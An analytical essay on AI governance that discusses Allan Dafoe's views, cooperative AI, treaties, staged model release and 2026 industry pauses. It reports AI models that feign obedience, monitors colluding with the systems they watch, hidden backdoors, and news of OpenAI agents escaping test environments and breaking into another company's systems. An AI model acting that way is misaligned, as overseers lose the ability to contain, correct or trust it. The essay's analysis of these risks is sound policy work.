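The most ambitious structural argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues including Krueger. The paper argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to companies that don't. Workers then lose their wages, and with them their power to strike or to influence companies by what they buy. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and the companies can use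 their profits to lobby against any attempt to reverse this.

Every AI system in this scenario might do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They accept that people could stay rich for a long time through investments or government payments while losing influence.

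The argument is hard to check early because it is compatible with prosperity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would be better evidence for the argument than anything available in 2025, though such a fall could have other causes.

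### Rules that bind every competitor

Zwetsloot and Dafoe end by proposing that social scientists and historians join the engineers, ethicists and biotechnology experts who already advise on AI, because many social scientists and historians study how wars, segregation and climate change come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They also want people to spend more time on shared norms and institutions. Within a country, the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise, whereas internationally, governments have to agree on the rules themselves.

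Such an agreement needs four things:

- a sufficiently common definition of the problem
- consensus on where to draw the lines
- technical means to monitor those lines
- political means to punish violations credibly

Monitoring will be especially difficult for autonomous weapons. A drone that needs human approval to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement.

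The article's precedents are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement may lack. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, those companies could develop substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the closer parallel, because it dealt with second-strike forces directly. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could be confident of retaliating, which gave both less reason to strike first or to build more missiles. Satellites allowed each side to check the other's radars and launch sites, so here a new technology made the situation safer. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left in 2002 because it wanted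 defences against smaller states such as North Korea. The treaty required only six months' notice to leave.

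## Where Dafoe thinks AI development can be steered

Treaties take years to negotiate, and members can leave. Another way to steer a technology is differential technological development, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this idea underlies the whole field of AGI safety, but he doubts that anyone can often do it deliberately.

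Dafoe's clearest example is the seatbelt, which someone could have developed before cars spread because it doesn't depend on the petrol engine. A society can also prepare a countermeasure, such as a vaccine against a disease it expects, or a substitute, such as solar power cheap enough that countries never come to rely on fossil fuels. The solar example is in tension with his suspicion that fossil fuels would have become dominant anyway.

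Developing a safety device early doesn't ensure that people will use it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seatbelt in 1959, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a belt. Many more wore one after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984.

Dafoe's own doubts are about foresight, because steering requires someone to find two workable paths at a moment when a push could decide between them, and then predict where each one leads. Knowing the next workable technical step is valuable, so companies are already looking for it. Predicting the consequences is harder still, because each invention makes others possible. Langdon Winner argued, for example, that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics because it needs central control and heavy security. But France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s and is still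 a democracy.

Wiblin replied that AI safety is an easier case. Nobody is campaigning for AI that ignores its instructions, so safety researchers only have to push further in a direction that almost everyone likes. Dafoe agreed that safety research is a very good bet, but said that if everyone wants something, somebody would probably have paid for it anyway.

### What companies would pay for anyway

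An AI assistant that ignores its users or insults them is a bad product. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to work on alignment, at least in the sense of getting a model to do what people intend. Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about AGI developed the method, but he suggests that without them it might have arrived roughly two years later, when companies found they needed it.

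Wiblin raised a harsher version, in which the safety researchers made things worse by speeding AI up. This is a serious worry because differential technological development depends on the gap between two dates. If companies can't sell a capable assistant until the training method exists, inventing the method two years early may also bring the assistants forward two years, leaving the gap unchanged. Wiblin answered that somebody had to invent the method eventually, which is probably true but doesn't show that inventing it early made anyone safer.

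Dafoe concludes that funders should look for work that the market won't supply in time, and he suggests research on deceptive AI. Customers complain when a model openly disobeys, but if it only pretends to obey, they don't complain until it does something serious. Companies would sell such a model without realising it was deceptive, so better methods of detecting deception wouldn't bring its release forward, and the gap really would widen.

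It is hard to tell from outside which work belongs in this category. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team now focuses more on getting its work into production. Safety research has to reach a product to protect anyone, though a sceptic could argue that a company would have paid anyway for any work it is willing to put in a product. The team's first highlight concerns norms around chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This seems closer to what Dafoe has in mind, since a company could let that reasoning become unreadable without losing customers.

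### The cooperative AI bet

Dafoe argues that alignment isn't enough for a good outcome, because two hostile governments could each have AI that does what they want and use it against each other. He also argues that a good outcome may not require solving alignment completely. If people had solved 90 per cent of the problem and countries could coordinate, they could limit AI to uses they knew were safe. This assumes that people can tell which uses are safe, but a deceptive model would hide that.

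Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at solving cooperation problems. Dafoe and several co-authors proposed it in a 2020 paper. The Oxford Martin School lists him as a founder and trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes this research.

Even very simple programs can cause problems when they interact. Dafoe mentions booksellers on Amazon whose pricing algorithms raised the price of a book to millions of dollars. In the best-known case, from 2011, seller A's program set its price at 0.9983 times seller B's, and B's program set its price at about 1.2706 times A's. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. At that rate, a 100-dollar book passes 20 million dollars in 52 rounds. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, and neither could detect that the resulting price was absurd.

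Dafoe wants AI systems to be skilled at finding a deal that suits both sides, if one exists. This is different from kindness, since someone who sends an AI system to negotiate the price of a house doesn't want it to be generous with their money. People often miss such deals because they hide what they would accept, fearing the other side will use it against them. Dafoe imagines putting both sides' AI delegates in a sealed box that lets out only a proposed deal or the news that there isn't one, so that the delegates could be frank with each other.

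This doesn't help if both sides know what the best deal is but each would gain by breaking it. Two AI companies might both prefer that they both slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Dafoe credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the most compelling solution he has heard. The rivals' AI systems would build a third system together, each would verify that it wasn't secretly biased, and both sides would let it decide. But Dafoe also says a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes a model's behaviour, could be very hard to detect. If so, neither side would have much reason to trust the third system.

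Wiblin wasn't sure that cooperation needed special funding, because any agent that is good at its job has to learn to work with others. Shulman and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, also expect cooperative skill to come as a by-product of AGI. Dafoe thinks some of that skill will, but gives reasons why AI systems might find cooperation harder than people do. Humans can read each other's faces and mostly want similar things. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, but an AI system that valued every dollar equally would take the bet if the odds were even slightly in its favour. A negotiator might be able to understand such a system by inspecting its internals, but its owner would have little reason to allow that.

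Dafoe's objection about the market applies here too. Companies will pay for agents that close sales, but few customers want to buy one that helps governments hostile to each other settle a dispute. By his own standard, the money should go to the second kind of agent.

Cooperation can also harm those left out of it, as when companies fix prices or students share answers in an exam. Dafoe compared cooperation to trade, which can lose someone an old customer but eventually leaves nearly everyone better off. But trade benefits people who have something to offer. Wiblin pointed to factory farming, where humans cooperate very well and the animals can't negotiate. Dafoe accepted this as a possible warning for humans, if AI systems come to deal with each other much more easily than with us.

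A more immediate danger for AI safety is that AI systems could collude. Developers often plan to have one system monitor another, which works only if the monitor doesn't side with the system it is watching. Dafoe calls such collusion probably one of the biggest downsides of the programme and wants researchers to investigate it early. He still favours taking the risk because he thinks so much depends on global coordination.

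### Several routes to AGI

Dafoe uses "AGI" to cover many possible systems, which developers could reach by different routes. He contrasts a world where AI is very good at cooperation but mediocre at materials science with one where it is superhuman at materials science but amateurish at cooperation.

Some safety researchers prefer the socially naive AI because it could still produce new materials and medicines but would be less able to outwit the people in charge of it. Wiblin associates this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Dafoe names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as its advocates. Dafoe prefers the cooperative AI because he expects rapid technological advances to cause disruption that a badly coordinated world can't manage. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one worries more about the AI itself or about what people will do to each other with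 it.

Developers may not be able to choose the order in which AI gains abilities, though. If the overlap between subjects that favours general systems extends to social skills, it will be hard to train a model that excels at materials science but bargains badly. Choosing the order is easiest if AI is less general than Dafoe expects.

### Advice, staged release and consent

Dafoe was already an informal adviser to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, when he decided to join the company. He thought he would be more useful inside, where he could see which decisions they faced. He also wanted to support leaders who take the stakes seriously and have the competence and wisdom to act on them. He says Hassabis and Legg are extremely impressive in these respects, though his praise is weak evidence for outsiders because they are his bosses.

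This route is compatible with his theory as long as the adviser chooses the right decisions to influence. A well-informed adviser might change how a company handles a crisis or how carefully it releases a model, but would find it much harder to persuade the company to fall two years behind its rivals.

A company can decide for itself how gradually to release a model. Dafoe describes Google's usual sequence as internal use, then a small group of trusted testers, then larger groups, and finally the public. Gradual release matters because tests can miss abilities that users discover months later. After a public release, Google can still add safeguards or change the model because it keeps the weights (the numbers that make the model work) on its own servers, whereas a developer that publishes the weights can't take them back.

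Wiblin asked whether somebody outside the company should decide if a model is too dangerous. Dafoe said governments and independent evaluators should have an important role, and that companies' own safety frameworks were a first attempt at a common standard. According to Google DeepMind (2025), outside experts including Apollo Research examined Gemini 3. But the final decision is still internal, since Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026).

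Google pays Dafoe and benefits if the public trusts large developers to manage these risks. Wiblin says in the interview when he switches from questioning Dafoe as a private individual to questioning him as a DeepMind employee. Dafoe discusses determinism and cooperative AI before the switch, and staged release and regulation after it.

Wiblin asked Dafoe about consent. People who campaign for a pause are angry that companies may be exposing everyone to a catastrophe when hardly anyone has been asked. They would at least want Congress or Parliament to vote that the benefits exceed the risks, though people in other countries have no representatives there. Dafoe took the concern seriously, and recalled proposals from the 1960s or 1970s to pay representative groups of citizens to study a technology and advise on it. But he denied that companies were proceeding without any democratic involvement,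 citing the press, non-profit organisations and government agencies such as the AI Safety Institutes.

This is a weak answer to the campaigners. A newspaper can criticise a training run and an institute can test the resulting model, but neither can stop the run or has to be asked for permission.

Wiblin also complained that nearly all the AI companies, with the possible exception of Meta, said they wanted binding rules but had never lobbied for a specific law that would cost them much. Dafoe replied that Google had worked hard to honour the voluntary commitments it made at the White House and at summits in Britain and South Korea, and was helping to draft the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The Act is binding, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The White House and summit commitments are promises, and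 Dafoe's own theory suggests that competition makes expensive promises hard to keep.

### Keeping the best models

This would matter less if anyone could soon train a dangerous model cheaply. Dafoe cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so the cost of reaching a given ability falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10 million in two years and $1 million in four.

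Dafoe thinks this may be manageable, because a two-year-old model is much worse than the best current one. Responsible developers could keep the best models and use them to defend everyone against people misusing older ones. He calls this "the win condition". Wiblin said the idea made him nervous because somebody always has to stay ahead, but that he couldn't think of an alternative.

The lead is now shorter than two years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the best public models. The lead is short because well-funded companies catch up quickly and then publish their weights, so criminals pay nothing for the training. Dafoe called open weights probably the most important way that these abilities spread. Cheaper training can't explain the short lead, because at Epoch's rate a $100 million model would still cost about $58 million after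 six months, which is far too much for most criminals. A lead of a few months can still be useful when models improve quickly, but defenders have to act within that time.

Anthropic tried something like this in 2026. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. They had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with extra safeguards. Anthropic's head of product management said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

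Software suits this strategy best because a company can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user. Dafoe warns that biology is different because a single bioweapon could do a lot of damage before a vaccine reached enough people, so defenders might need to spend far more than the attacker.

The win condition also assumes that the danger comes from people with inferior models, but it can also come from a leading developer's own models. A company can't defend everyone with its best model if it can't reliably contain that model. During an internal test in the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, Fortune (2026) reported.

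### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI responded in August by pausing some training for two weeks. Anthropic had just said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, Anthropic had paused some training too.

Despite OpenAI's improvements, its agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September. Kahn (2026) reported another pause in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

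So competition did not make stopping impossible. But an eleven-day pause is too short to show whether a company could sustain a year-long one, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in preventing another escape. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public, and Fortune observed that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. That kind of competition helps, as long as investors can distinguish a safe company from one that only looks safe. The episode also supports Dafoe's point about timing, because market incentives led to better containment only after the models had escaped.

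OpenAI has since argued that it can't do this alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Dafoe's theory would predict this from a company that wants to be careful but doesn't want to be the only one.

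Altman and Brockman didn't say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but this may miss some important progress. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that, as he understood it, OpenAI's o1 became much better at several tasks through extra training and tools added to an older model, rather than through a new underlying model.

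MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to be able to enforce a much stricter limit. (This is Peter Barnett, not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.) In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they favour building the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally, which they call an "Off Switch", and later using it to halt frontier AI work everywhere. A halt that binds every country would remove the disadvantage of stopping first, but it would require more coordination between rival powers than any AI agreement has achieved so far.

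National laws are easier to pass, and they can at least bind competitors within one country. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is close to the permission that Wiblin's campaigners want, although it would come after training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

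None of the three bills is law, but the companies could answer Wiblin's complaint by supporting one that would constrain them. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then today's best models will probably have open-weight equivalents.
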